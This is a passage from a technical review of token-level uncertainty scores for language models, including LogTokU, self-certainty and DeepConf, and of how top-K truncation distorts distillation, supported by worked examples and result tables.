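|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 1.37 | 1.39 | 1.16 |
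| 10 | 0.081 | 2.11 | 2.30 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 0.103 | 2.80 | 3.00 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 0.130 | 4.49 | 4.61 | 1.16 |

Raising K from four to ten adds six tokens with a combined probability of 0.000003. The renormalised entropy stays the same to two decimals, but EU rises by more than 60%. AU stays close to ln K throughout, so it mostly reflects the choice of K.

The choice of K can also make LogTokU rank steps in the wrong order. Suppose only one token stands out, with a logit of 20, and the next nine have logits of 6.2. After renormalising, the first token holds more than 99.99% of the probability, so the step belongs in the quadrant for fixed phrases. With K = 10, however, AU is 2.14 and EU is 0.117, both higher than for the choice among four good tokens, so LogTokU would rate the nearly certain step as less reliable. The single token would need a logit of about 57 to match the EU of the four-way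 choice.

With K = 4, AU ranks the two steps correctly, but EU is still higher for the nearly certain step (0.094 against 0.050). Averaging over several logits makes EU rise whenever fewer tokens are plausible, regardless of what the model has learned. Setting K = 1 would avoid this, but AU would then always be zero.

The example has an unusually sharp drop after the fourth token. Narashiman and colleagues found that real logits decline more smoothly, roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the rank. With a slope of 1.5 and a top logit of 20, EU would be 0.053 for K = 10 and 0.064 for K = 100. K then matters much less, but scores computed with different values of K still aren't comparable.

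Ma et al. and Cui et al. both justify the cut as noise removal and cite the top-nσ paper. But the formulas would need a cut even if the low logits were informative, because Dirichlet parameters must be positive and logits can be negative. Subtracting 15 from every logit in the four-token example leaves the probabilities unchanged but puts the tail at −8.8. With K = 10, EU would then be −0.37, which is meaningless.

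As this case shows, keeping the top K doesn't guarantee positive parameters, so Cui and colleagues also apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Ma and colleagues decided against applying ReLU to the whole vocabulary instead of cutting it, because so many tokens have very low logits. In the original example, where all logits are positive, the full-vocabulary EU would be 0.139. The four leading tokens would change that figure by less than a hundredth of a percent, so the tail would determine EU almost completely. That is a good reason to cut the tail, but it comes from giving every logit equal weight in an average, and it would hold whether or not the tail's logits were random.

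### Whether training sets the level of the logits

EU is useful only if the overall level of the logits means something. Adding a constant to every logit changes EU, but not the probabilities or the cross-entropy loss. Ma and colleagues nevertheless offer a proof that training accumulates evidence, in which each step of gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss raises the sum of the top K logits and so lowers EU.

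The proof treats each logit as a number that training can adjust directly. With η for the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, the logit of the right token rises by η(1 − p), where p is its probability. Every other token's logit falls by η times its own probability. Over the whole vocabulary, these changes add up to exactly zero. If the right token is among the top K, the sum of the top K logits rises by

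η × ε

where ε is the tail mass. Suppose the right token in the four-token example is the first one. Leaving out the factor η, its logit rises by 0.50 and those of the other three leading tokens fall by 0.25, 0.12 and 0.08. The four together gain 0.05, and the tail loses 0.05.

The top K logits thus gain exactly what the tail loses. The proof shows that training separates the head from the tail. This separation is a difference between logits, so the full softmax preserves it. The proof doesn't show that training sets the logits' common level.

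The proof also assumes that the right token is always in the top K. When it isn't, the sum of the top K logits falls. On average, each example changes the sum by η times the difference between how often the right token is in the top K and the probability the model gives the top K. Once these two match, evidence stops accumulating on average, even with more examples.

To compare three examples with 3,000 in the same simplified setting, suppose the right token is always one of three answers. Once the tail mass is small, training for a thousand times as many steps raises each answer's logit by about 6.9, the natural log of 1,000, and reduces the tail mass to about a thousandth of its earlier value. The logits therefore don't behave like counts, which would have grown a thousandfold. More importantly, the tail mass in the full softmax distribution still reflects the amount of training. That information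 is lost only when a program drops the tail and renormalises.

The best defence of LogTokU is that initialisation and weight decay fix the level in practice, even though the loss does not. A model computes all its logits from the same output matrix, so the average logit in any context is the hidden state multiplied by the matrix's average row. Since the loss gradient sums to zero over the vocabulary, plain gradient descent never moves that average row. If the row starts near zero, the average logit tends to stay near zero in every context. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, pulls the row closer to zero. A logit of 20 would then be roughly 20 above the vocabulary's average in every context.

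This is plausible, but it isn't guaranteed. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale the update for each weight separately, so the changes to the average row no longer cancel exactly. Some models also use the same matrix to embed input tokens, which changes it in other ways. Some developers add a z-loss, which sets the overall level of the logits by pushing the logarithm of the softmax total towards zero. If it succeeded completely, every logit would equal its token's log-probability. Log-probabilities are never positive, so none of them could be a Dirichlet parameter.

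Even if the reply is correct, the top logits are meaningful because of how far they are from the other logits in the vocabulary. Subtracting the average logit before computing EU would make that comparison explicit and remove the effect of adding a constant to every logit, but it requires all the logits.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that LogTokU doesn't work with most commercial models, which don't return logits, or with small models trained by distillation, whose logits lose the strength of evidence. Distillation trains a model to reproduce a larger model's output probabilities. However, its gradient is the difference between two probability vectors, so it also sums to zero over the vocabulary. Ordinary training is the special case in which one vector gives the right token a probability of 1, so if learning from probabilities erases the level of the logits, ordinary training doesn't preserve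 it any better.

### How well LogTokU finds wrong answers

The score could be useful even if the theory is weak. Ma and colleagues tested it with six Llama models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They scored each answer by averaging the reliability of its least reliable tokens. In the main comparison, an answer counted as correct if it scored above 0.5 on BLEURT, a trained measure of how closely a text matches a reference. A second comparison used Llama 3 8B to judge whether each answer agreed with the reference answers. The table shows the AUROC in percent for LogTokU and for the best competing method, which was entropy for every model in the main comparison.

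| Model | Entropy, BLEURT | LogTokU, BLEURT | Best competitor, judge | LogTokU, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64.3 | 71.8 | 55.3 | 59.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 72.5 | 79.8 | 59.0 | 61.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 69.1 | 71.8 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 3B | 68.6 | 71.0 | 64.8 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.5 | 73.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 64.0 | 69.7 | 56.8 | 61.0 |

LogTokU's lead is 2 to 8 points when answers are graded with BLEURT, and zero to about 4 with the judge. Its AUROC with the judge is never above 67%. BLEURT scores depend on wording as well as truth, so an uncertainty score that tracks wording could do well in the main comparison. Semantic entropy and other methods that compare ten sampled answers did poorly with BLEURT, mostly below 60%, but came close to LogTokU for some models with the judge.

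They turned entropy into a reliability score by averaging 1/H over the tokens, which may also have put entropy at a disadvantage. If two tokens have entropies of 2 and 0.001 nats, their average reliability is about 500, almost entirely because of the confident token. AU stays much further from zero with typical logits, so this problem affects LogTokU less. A plain average of entropies, like the one Moslonka and colleagues used, would have been a fairer comparison.

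Ma and colleagues don't state how many logits they used. They report results for several values of K, but that K is the number of response tokens they averaged. Changing it also changes the results of the probability baseline, which uses no list of logits. With Llama 2 13B, LogTokU's AUROC was 79.8% when they averaged the 25 least reliable tokens. This was the best of the seven settings and is the figure in the main comparison. When they averaged all the tokens in the response, it was 69.1%, and entropy was only 0.3 points behind. The experiments don't test the effect of the number of logits, although that number is very important in the formulas.

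The other application tests EU alone. SemEval is a collection of tweets, each with one or more correct labels from a list of 11 emotions. The model always gave its most likely label and could add the second most likely. A correct second label earned a point, and a wrong one could cancel the point earned by the first. With LogTokU, the model added the second label when EU was low.

LogTokU had the highest score for all six models. It scored 86.2% for Llama 2 13B, compared with 74.9% for the best competitor, and 83.9% for Llama 3 3B, compared with 82.3%. But the probability baseline added a second label when the top probability was high. If the top label has a probability of 0.99, the second can have at most 0.01, so this rule tends to add a second label when that label is least likely. The entropy baseline added one when entropy was high. High entropy can mean that two labels are likely, but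 it can also mean that the probability is spread over many labels. Ma and colleagues didn't include the natural rule, which would use the second label's own probability. The experiment therefore doesn't show that EU contains information about the second label that probabilities lack.

### An independent test and later uses

Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, compared LogTokU with a much simpler score, the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer. They tested three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on three sets of questions. Each cell gives the AUROC in percent, first for the average log-probability and then for LogTokU.

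| Model | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar1-9B | 59.7 / 54.1 | 77.4 / 68.3 | 75.7 / 66.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.1 / 64.2 | 77.4 / 77.3 | 63.5 / 56.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 54.5 / 48.9 | 80.6 / 61.1 | 68.3 / 79.1 |

LogTokU was better in two of nine cases and about 4 points worse on average. This isn't an exact replication, because Zhou and colleagues used other models, averaged the ten least reliable tokens and used −AU × EU as the reliability score instead of 1/(AU × EU). Even so, a method that recovered evidence hidden by softmax should outperform a score computed from one probability per token more often than this.

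They also trained simple classifiers on the models' hidden states, which usually did better than both scores. In one version, they used EU to choose which token's hidden state to use. This beat using the last token in only three of nine cases, all with the Fanar model and by at most 1.2 points. Averaging hidden states over several tokens worked better.

Another of their experiments shows that EU can fall when misleading context leads a model to answer wrongly. They took questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, had GPT-4.1 mini write misleading background passages, and sampled 15 answers to each question with and without the passage. They then looked at questions that a model mostly answered correctly on its own and mostly got wrong when given the passage. With the passage, the EU of the most confident tokens generally shifted lower and varied less. The effect was strongest for Gemma3-12B,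 while gpt-oss-20B stayed relatively stable. If EU measured a lack of knowledge, one might expect it to rise when the passage contradicts what the model has learned.

In one example, a passage stated that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 US election. Qwen2.5-7B repeated the name with a top logit of 45.28. The passage made the next token easy to predict, which produces high logits whether or not the passage is true.

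The highest logit, an older confidence score, has a related weakness. Researchers have long used it to detect unfamiliar inputs to image classifiers and other networks, and EU with K = 1 ranks steps exactly as this score does. *Unified Uncertainty Calibration* (2023) warns that the score often indicates growing certainty as inputs move far from the training data, where a measure of epistemic uncertainty should indicate growing uncertainty.

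Other researchers have nevertheless adopted LogTokU. A survey, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), lists it among the scores that need only one token distribution and no training. Cui and colleagues extend it to models that return only text. They train a small proxy model on a larger model's answers, run each new answer through the proxy, and compute AU and EU from the proxy's logits. They report an average AUROC improvement of 18.2% over the strongest competing methods for such models. That figure is for the whole system, including the proxy's training, so it doesn't show how much the Dirichlet formulas contribute.

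*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) uses AU and EU to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. The robot's model outputs tokens that encode movements. For each token, the method computes the entropy, the negative log-probability, AU and EU, then feeds the series to a small neural network. When trained on labels for individual steps, the network triggered a help request at 47% of steps in failed attempts and 5% in successful ones. A threshold on entropy alone triggered requests at 12% and 3% of steps, respectively. Because the network had four inputs and could use their order in time, we can't attribute the improvement to AU and EU.

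Training appears to matter more than the choice of formula. *UT-ACA* (2026) tried to detect uncertain tokens in the output of Llama 3.1 8B. The standard deviation of the top ten logits, used without training, missed most of them. An evidential detector trained on labelled tokens and the model's hidden states found 74% of them, with a mean accuracy of 71%.

### The criticism of evidential learning

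Even networks trained to output Dirichlet parameters may not learn meaningful amounts of evidence. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis, 2026) summarises proofs by Bengs and colleagues and by Juergens and colleagues that standard evidential losses are lowest when the predicted distribution collapses to a single point.

They show that something similar happens in their own model, which predicts how likely people are to click on search results. Suppose people clicked on a result 7 times out of 10. A click probability of 0.7 fits these data best. A distribution spread around 0.7 includes values that fit less well, so its average fit is worse, and training keeps narrowing the distribution around 0.7. The total evidence would grow without limit, as it would with 7,000 clicks out of 10,000, even though the second case has a thousand times as much data.

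Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis also cite a defence by Meinert and colleagues, who consider evidential learning a useful heuristic rather than an exact measure of epistemic uncertainty. In practice, developers add regularisation or stop training before the distribution collapses, and the results can still be informative. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis also use the approach as a heuristic.

LogTokU involves no evidential training, so it avoids the collapse, but nothing in training connects its Dirichlet distribution to the amount of data. Nemani and colleagues show one way to make that connection. They run a teacher model with many different prompts and train a student's Dirichlet distribution to match the spread of the teacher's predictions. When the predictions disagree, a distribution that is too narrow fits them badly, so the loss depends on the total evidence α₀, and adding a constant to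 the student's logits changes it.

Their student classifies text into a fixed set of categories, so it has no long tail to discard. It also needs extra regularisation to keep α₀ from growing too large. Nemani and colleagues considered fixing α₀ at one value for every input, but the student could then not represent more epistemic uncertainty about one input than another.

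## Confidence scores that depend on the whole vocabulary

Unlike LogTokU, a score called self-certainty compares the top logits with the rest of the vocabulary. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) introduced it as a way to pick the best of several answers a model samples for one question. Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight, so it depends almost entirely on tokens that truncation rules discard.

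### Distance from a uniform distribution

Self-certainty is the KL divergence between the model's distribution and a uniform one, which gives each of the V tokens a probability of 1/V:

self-certainty = −(1/V) Σ ln(V × p(v))

The score is zero when all tokens are equally likely, and it has no upper limit. An answer's score is the average of its tokens' scores.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. This formula weights tokens by the uniform distribution, so each token counts for 1/V. Weighting them by the model's own probabilities would give ln V − H, which ranks steps exactly as entropy does.

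The formula is easier to interpret in terms of logits. Write L for the logarithm of the softmax total, ln Σ exp(z(u)). Softmax makes each token's log-probability z(v) − L, so the average log-probability over the vocabulary is the mean logit minus L. Substituting this gives

self-certainty = L − (mean logit) − ln V

L equals the top logit plus the top token's surprisal, so it is only slightly above the top logit when one token dominates. The score therefore measures how far the highest logits are above the mean logit. Adding a constant to every logit raises L and the mean equally, so the score doesn't change.

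In the four-token example, L is 20.7, the mean logit is 6.2 and ln V is 11.5, so self-certainty is about 3.0. The four leading tokens contribute −0.0004 to this score. If the tail mass fell from 5% to 1%, the score would rise to about 4.6. With an evenly spread tail, self-certainty is practically −ln ε, so it measures only the tail mass ε. It would also be 3.0 if a single token held all 95%, although the next token would then be much more predictable.

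A program has to compute the score before any truncation, because a single token with zero probability makes the score infinite. The score also depends on temperature. Kang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, and dividing the example's logits by 0.6 would raise its score from 3.0 to 11.9.

Scores for real answers are higher than in the example. Kang and colleagues show two answers by Llama 3.1 8B to a question about the price of 16 glasses. The correct one scored 17.81 and the wrong one 17.13. With this model's vocabulary, a score of 17.81 means the average log-probability is about −29.6, so a typical token in the vocabulary has a probability of around one in seven trillion. The difference of 0.68 means such a token was about half as likely in the correct answer as in the wrong one.

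### Choosing one of many answers

For their main comparison, Kang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer the questions in LiveBench-Math, a set published after the model's release. They sampled 64 answers per question with top-p at 0.9, and used each score to choose an answer from the first 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. They compared self-certainty with perplexity, which depends only on the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, and with entropy and the sum of squared probabilities. Only the answers chosen by self-certainty kept improving up to 64 samples. Results for the other scores levelled off or got worse after 16.

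Length may explain part of this, since the other scores tended to be higher for longer answers, while self-certainty was nearly independent of length. On harder competition problems from the MATH dataset, perplexity also favoured responses that never reached an answer, often because the model had started to repeat itself. Self-certainty gave those responses low scores.

Majority voting, which picks the most common final answer, still did better than self-certainty. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with 64 samples per question, or 32 for LiveBench-Math. In CRUXEval, the task is to give the output of short programs.

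| Dataset | First usable answer | Highest self-certainty | Majority vote | Ranked vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math | 17.7 | 22.0 | 26.3 | 26.7 |
| GSM8K | 82.1 | 88.9 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| MATH | 49.1 | 56.7 | 63.4 | 64.1 |
| CRUXEval | 42.9 | 45.8 | 50.4 | 50.9 |

The ranked vote combines the two methods by ordering the N answers by self-certainty and giving the answer at rank r (N − r + 1)^p votes, with p = 1.2 here. At p = 0 this is an ordinary majority vote, and when p is large enough the top-ranked answer always wins. The gains over majority voting are below one point, and the best p varied with the number of samples, so these results are weak evidence that self-certainty adds much to a vote.

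Kang and colleagues also tried choosing the final answer with the highest average self-certainty, but accuracy on MATH fell from 46.9% with 8 samples to 32.9% with 64. Under this method, an answer that appears only once can be chosen because of one unusually high score, and more samples produce more such outliers.

Self-certainty is more useful where answers can't be matched and counted. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, it beat greedy decoding with both Llama 3.1 8B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

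In *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation*, Legrand, Kardos and colleagues (2026) apply the score during generation. At each reasoning step, their program samples 2, 4 or 8 continuations, keeps the one with the highest self-certainty and continues from it, for up to 40 steps. They tested five Qwen and Llama models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on 500 MATH problems, and on 100 GSM8K problems in English and Danish. The method generally beat greedy decoding, and it often matched or beat majority voting with a similar number of tokens. Part of its lead over greedy decoding on MATH may come from a higher token limit, since greedy answers had to end within 1,500 tokens while each of the 40 steps could take up to 300.

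Correct solutions had higher self-certainty from the earliest steps. Legrand and colleagues therefore tried sampling 16 candidates in only the first three steps, and this produced most of the gain.

This shows that a score dominated by the tail can find better answers, but not that the tail is the reason. A score that takes logarithms of only the leading tokens' probabilities might have done as well.

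Kang and colleagues also tested replacing the uniform distribution with the frequencies of tokens in the model's own answers to MATH training problems, which gives almost no weight to most of the vocabulary. Using 64 samples, accuracy on MATH was 56.8% with the new weights and 56.5% with the uniform ones. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 88.6% with the uniform weights to 86.4% with the new ones, which they attribute to the difference between the two sets of problems. So equal weights are not essential, at least on MATH. But most tokens that are common in mathematics are still improbable at any given step, so the new score still depends on low-probability tokens, though on a different set of them.

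### The same idea with twenty tokens

DeepConf does remove most of the tail. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, define a token's confidence as minus the average log-probability of the k most likely tokens:

confidence = −(1/k) Σ ln p(v), summed over the top k

Their example code requests the top 20 tokens. They also call the average of this quantity over an answer "self-certainty", so the name now refers to both a score over the whole vocabulary and one over twenty tokens.

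A high score is supposed to mean that the model is certain. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) explains that when one token has nearly all the probability, the next most likely tokens have tiny probabilities with very negative logarithms. So most of the score comes from unlikely tokens. In the four-token example with k = 20, sixteen of the twenty tokens are tail tokens.

| Step | Entropy | Self-certainty | Confidence, k = 4 | Confidence, k = 20 |
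|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four leading tokens, tail of 5% | 1.88 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| Four leading tokens, tail of 1% | 1.32 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 13.2 |
| One leading token, tail of 5% | 0.77 | 3.0 | 10.9 | 13.8 |

With k = 20, the score depends on both the size of the tail and the number of leading tokens, whereas self-certainty depends only on the tail. With k = 4, a smaller tail slightly lowers the confidence, which is the wrong direction.

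The top-20 score, unlike self-certainty, can wrongly indicate high confidence when probability is spread across the whole vocabulary. If all 100,000 tokens were equally likely, self-certainty would be zero, but the top-20 score would be 11.5, almost the same as in the first row. The score is lowest, at 3.0, when twenty tokens share all the probability equally. It rises if one of them takes most of the probability, or if probability moves to tokens outside the top 20, because all twenty probabilities then shrink.

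The leak can reverse a ranking in more realistic distributions. Suppose logits fall linearly with the logarithm of the rank, as they nearly do in Narashiman and colleagues' measurements. As the slope flattens from 1.7 to 1.4 to 1.2, self-certainty falls from 7.1 to 4.3 to 2.7, but top-20 confidence falls from 4.32 to 4.09 and then rises to 4.17. Renormalising the twenty probabilities before taking logarithms restores the order, at 4.23, 3.82 and 3.59, so fixing this flaw doesn't require the rest of the vocabulary.

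The leak may seldom matter in mathematics, where the top 20 tokens usually hold nearly all the probability. Fu and colleagues tested DeepConf mainly on competition mathematics, with five reasoning models of 8 to 120 billion parameters. For each problem they generated 4,096 solutions and repeatedly drew 512 of them for a vote. Averaged over 23 combinations of model and dataset, the majority vote was right 83.0% of the time, and weighting each vote by its solution's average confidence also gave 83.0%.

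We would expect this from scores that share a large offset. In the example about glasses, a self-certainty of 17.81 would get only 4% more weight than one of 17.13. Summing self-certainties had the same problem in Kang and colleagues' experiments, scoring 63.5% on MATH against 63.4% for an unweighted vote. Subtracting a constant from every score would change these weights but not the ranking.

Ranking solutions by confidence avoids the offset. When Fu and colleagues kept only the most confident tenth of the solutions, average accuracy rose to 83.9%, but individual results changed greatly in both directions. On problems from HMMT, a mathematics tournament, one 8-billion-parameter model rose from 69.6% to 84.3%, while gpt-oss-120b fell from 92.9% to 80.3%. They attribute such losses to the model being confident in wrong answers.

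Ranking solutions by their weakest stretch worked slightly better, at 84.4%. This version averages confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and uses the lowest average as the score, so a program can also abandon a solution as soon as its confidence drops. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) uses a 64-token window for problems with shorter solutions. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* points out that a solution shorter than the window gets its average confidence as its score. A longer solution has more windows and therefore more chances to contain a low-confidence one, which can lower its score even if its tokens are typically just as certain.

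Giannone and colleagues compared several of these methods using 32 solutions per problem from Qwen3-4B. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in two competitions.

| Problems | Majority vote | DeepConf | Self-certainty | Low entropy near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 72.5 | 72.7 | 67.5 | 74.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 60.8 | 62.7 | 50.0 | 52.5 |
| AIME 2026 | 65.8 | 70.7 | 51.7 | 64.2 |
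| HMMT 2025 | 30.8 | 30.7 | 35.0 | 38.3 |
| HMMT 2026 | 28.5 | 25.5 | 34.8 | 37.1 |

Voting works when the right answer is common among the samples, as it is on most AIME problems. It fails on HMMT because right answers are often too rare to win the vote, and scoring each solution separately works better there.

Entropy leads self-certainty in every row, which is hard to reconcile with Kang and colleagues' result. Part of this lead comes from tuning, because the table reports the best variant of each confidence method on each set of problems. With one fixed entropy rule, Giannone and colleagues got 67.5, 49.9, 54.2, 35.0 and 34.8, nearly the same as with self-certainty. Giving the tail equal weight brought no visible advantage on these problems.

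### Top ten against the whole vocabulary

Giannone and colleagues also computed entropy and self-certainty in two ways, once from the whole vocabulary and once from only the ten most probable tokens. They used the last 2,048 tokens of each response to mathematics, science and programming questions. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.9999 for entropy and between 0.90 and 0.94 for self-certainty. The two versions of self-certainty differed by about 28.5 on average.

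They describe this difference as a constant shift that arises because the uniform distribution covers ten tokens in one version and the whole vocabulary in the other. A constant shift would be harmless because it wouldn't change a ranking. But replacing a vocabulary of about 150,000 with ten tokens changes the ln V term by only 9.6, so the rest of the shift must have another source. The shift also varied, with a standard deviation of 3.1 to 3.5, even though ln V is the same at every step. It depends on how far most of the vocabulary lies below the top ten tokens, which varies between steps.

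The linear correlations, also between 0.90 and 0.94, imply that the top-ten score leaves 12–19% of the variation in the full score unexplained. This remainder could be useful or unrelated to whether an answer is right. Giannone and colleagues measured how closely the two versions agree but did not test whether the full one picks better answers. Their comparison on engineering designs used only entropy.

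### Information or a zero point

In the logit formula, the tail affects self-certainty mainly through the mean logit at each step, so the formula suggests testing how much that mean varies between steps. If it were the same at every step, the tail would only shift every score by the same constant. Self-certainty would then rise and fall with L, which depends almost entirely on the top logits when the tail mass is small.

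Training may keep the mean logit close to zero in every context, as the defence of LogTokU assumes. Anyone running a model can check this by recording the mean logit at each step and seeing how much it varies.

If the mean logit does vary from step to step, one could test whether the variation matters by recomputing self-certainty with the model's long-run average in place of each step's own mean logit, then choosing again among the same sampled answers. If the choices were right equally often, the low-probability tokens served only as a reference level. If accuracy fell, the step-to-step variation in their logits carried information about correctness.

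People who receive only the top 20 log-probabilities cannot recover the logits, because each log-probability is a logit minus L. Even if the tail serves only as a zero point, their list lacks the quantity that self-certainty would then track. To find out what they lose, one could train one predictor of correctness on the 20 log-probabilities and the answer's length, train a second with full self-certainty as an added input, and compare the two on new questions. The first predictor has to be flexible, since a crude summary of the 20 numbers would make the full score look more useful than it is. If the second predictor did better, that would show that the short list is insufficient, but the missing information could still be in the level of the top logits rather than in the tail itself. The substitution test would distinguish these two possibilities.

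## What models learn from truncated probabilities

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's token probabilities. To test what truncation loses, researchers can train one student on the teacher's full distribution and another on a truncated version, then compare the students. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) argued that even a teacher's very small probabilities carry information, because some wrong answers are much more probable than others and these differences show how the teacher generalises.

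Researchers usually truncate to save storage, since Llama 3's full distributions for a billion tokens of training text would fill 257 terabytes.

### Overconfident students

The standard distillation loss is the KL divergence between the teacher's distribution q and the student's distribution p:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(v) ln (q(v) / p(v))

The gradient of the distillation loss with respect to the student's logit for token v is p(v) − q(v), where p(v) is the student's probability for the token and q(v) is the teacher's. Training therefore lowers the logits of tokens that the student considers more likely than the teacher does, raises the logits of tokens it considers less likely, and stops when the two models agree.

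Suppose a program keeps the teacher's top K tokens and renormalises them, while the student still computes its softmax over the whole vocabulary. The gradient becomes p(v) − q(v)/(1 − ε) for a token in the head and p(v) for a token in the tail. A head token's gradient is zero only when p(v) equals the inflated value q(v)/(1 − ε). A tail token's gradient is always positive, so training keeps lowering its logit. In the four-token example, training moves the student's probability towards 0.526 for a token to which the teacher gives 0.50, and towards zero for each of the other 99,996 tokens.

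Skipping the renormalisation doesn't prevent the inflation. The gradient for a head token is then (1 − ε)p(v) − q(v), which is zero at the same inflated value. The student's probabilities must add up to 1, and the targets assign none of that to the tail, so training pushes all of it into the head.

This raises the student's loss when the next token comes from the tail. If the student in the example cut its tail mass from 5% to 0.1%, its loss would fall by 0.05 nats on tokens in the head and rise by 3.9 nats on tokens in the tail. Its average loss would rise by 0.15 nats.

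*The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) lists several studies that found truncation harmful. One of these studies pretrained a student model with 300 million parameters. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Training targets | Loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Next token in the text, no distillation | 2.81 | 1.2% |
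| Teacher's top 12 tokens | 2.87 | 4.7% |
| Teacher's full distribution | 2.75 | 0.7% |

Distilling from the top 12 tokens was worse than not distilling at all, and it hurt calibration much more than it hurt the loss.

Overconfidence doesn't necessarily make a student model's writing worse. *When Mean CE Fails* (Guo, Dennis and colleagues, 2026) distilled a 34-million-parameter model, trained on simple short stories, into students of the same size. Training on the top five tokens instead of the full vocabulary raised the students' mean loss from 1.489 to 1.708 but lowered the median from 0.632 to 0.525. The arithmetic above shows the same pattern, in which most tokens gain a little and a few lose a lot. A judge model also gave the top-five student's stories the highest rating, 2.06 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.92 for the student trained on the full distribution.

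The difference in ratings is small and the models are tiny, but the direction of the difference makes sense. Training on top-five targets teaches the student to avoid unlikely tokens, much as truncated sampling excludes them during generation. This may improve the student's writing for the same reason that truncated sampling improves text, but it also makes the student's probabilities for unlikely tokens less accurate.

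### Replacing the missing probability

The table compares several ways to account for the probability that truncation removes. It shows the average target each one gives in the four-token example, assuming that the training text follows the teacher's distribution.

| Target | First token | Whole tail | How the tail's mass is spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 0.500 | 0.05 | As in the teacher |
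| Top 4, renormalised | 0.526 | 0 | No mass to spread |
| Remainder spread evenly | 0.500 | 0.05 | Equally |
| Tail bucket | 0.500 | 0.05 | Left to the student |
| Remainder to the correct token | 0.525 | 0.0025 | As in the text |
| Random sampling | 0.500 | 0.05 | As in the teacher |

Spreading the remainder evenly is exact here only because the example's tail is flat. In the earlier distribution, whose logits fall along a line with a slope of 1.7, the token at rank 21 has a probability of 0.0028. With K = 20, even spreading would give that token a probability of about 0.0000008, less than 1/3,000 of the correct value. It would also give the same probability to tokens that make no sense in the context.

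With a tail bucket, the student learns how much probability belongs outside the top K and nothing about where it goes. If m is the student's own tail mass, the gradient for a tail token is

p(v) × (1 − ε/m)

When m is larger than ε, training lowers every tail logit, and it lowers the logits of the tail tokens with the highest student probability the most. When m equals ε, the gradient is zero regardless of how the student distributes that mass among the tail tokens.

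Giving the remaining 5% of probability to the correct token, the one that comes next in the training text, amounts to mixing two losses, with a weight of 0.95 on top-K distillation and 0.05 on ordinary next-token training. The correct token lies in the tail only 5% of the time, so the tail receives just 0.25% of the target probability on average, and the leading token's target is almost as inflated as with plain truncation. The student still gets some training on the tail tokens that occur.

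Random sampling removes the bias by drawing N tokens from the teacher's distribution, allowing repeats, and setting each token's target to its share of the draws. A token with probability q(v) makes up a share q(v) of the draws on average, so the average target is the teacher's full distribution. The gradient is p(v) minus the target, so it is also correct on average.

A single sample of 12 draws gives a crude estimate of the distribution. It has a 46% chance of containing at least one tail token, and a tail token drawn once gets a target of 0.083, about 170,000 times its true probability. Over many positions these errors cancel, because the target is far too high in the rare cases when the token is drawn and slightly too low in all the others. The error from top-K truncation has the same sign at every position, so more data doesn't remove it.

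In the study with the 300-million-parameter student, the gradient from the top 12 tokens pointed 58° away from the gradient of the full distribution, so only about half of an update's length went in the intended direction. With random sampling at 12 tokens, the angle was 4°.

People who run the teacher themselves can avoid the choice by storing its final hidden state, which they can multiply by the output matrix to recover every logit. Khanbayov and Kurban calculate that this takes 8 kilobytes per token for Qwen3-8B, compared with 304 kilobytes for all the logits. The stored state could also be used to compute any uncertainty score later, including scores that need the whole vocabulary.

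### When the student is renormalised too

Many recent methods renormalise both the teacher's and the student's probabilities over the teacher's top K tokens before comparing them. This stops the loss from shrinking the student's tail, but it doesn't train the tail to match the teacher's. Adding the same constant to the student's logits for those K tokens changes its tail mass but not its renormalised probabilities, so the loss can't depend on the tail mass, as Khanbayov and Kurban prove. For example, if K were four and the teacher had a tail of 0.5% and the student one of 5%, the loss would be zero as long as their renormalised probabilities matched.

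One experiment measured the effect of truncation by distilling Llama 3.1 8B into a one-billion-parameter Llama model, with truncated targets that kept only the teacher's 256 most likely tokens (K = 256). The teacher's average tail mass, the probability it gave to tokens outside the top 256, was 2.2%. The student's tail mass was 7.8% after training on truncated targets and 4.7% after training on full ones. Adding the ordinary next-token loss, as most recipes do, lowered the truncated student's tail mass to 5.4%, but this was still further from the teacher's than before distillation. The extra probability went mainly to short, common word fragments such as "re" and "un", which tend to fall just outside the top 256.

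Huang and Wei (2026), in *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation*, found a much more serious version of the problem in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities at each position. They study the reverse KL loss, KL(p ‖ q), which weights tokens by the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's.

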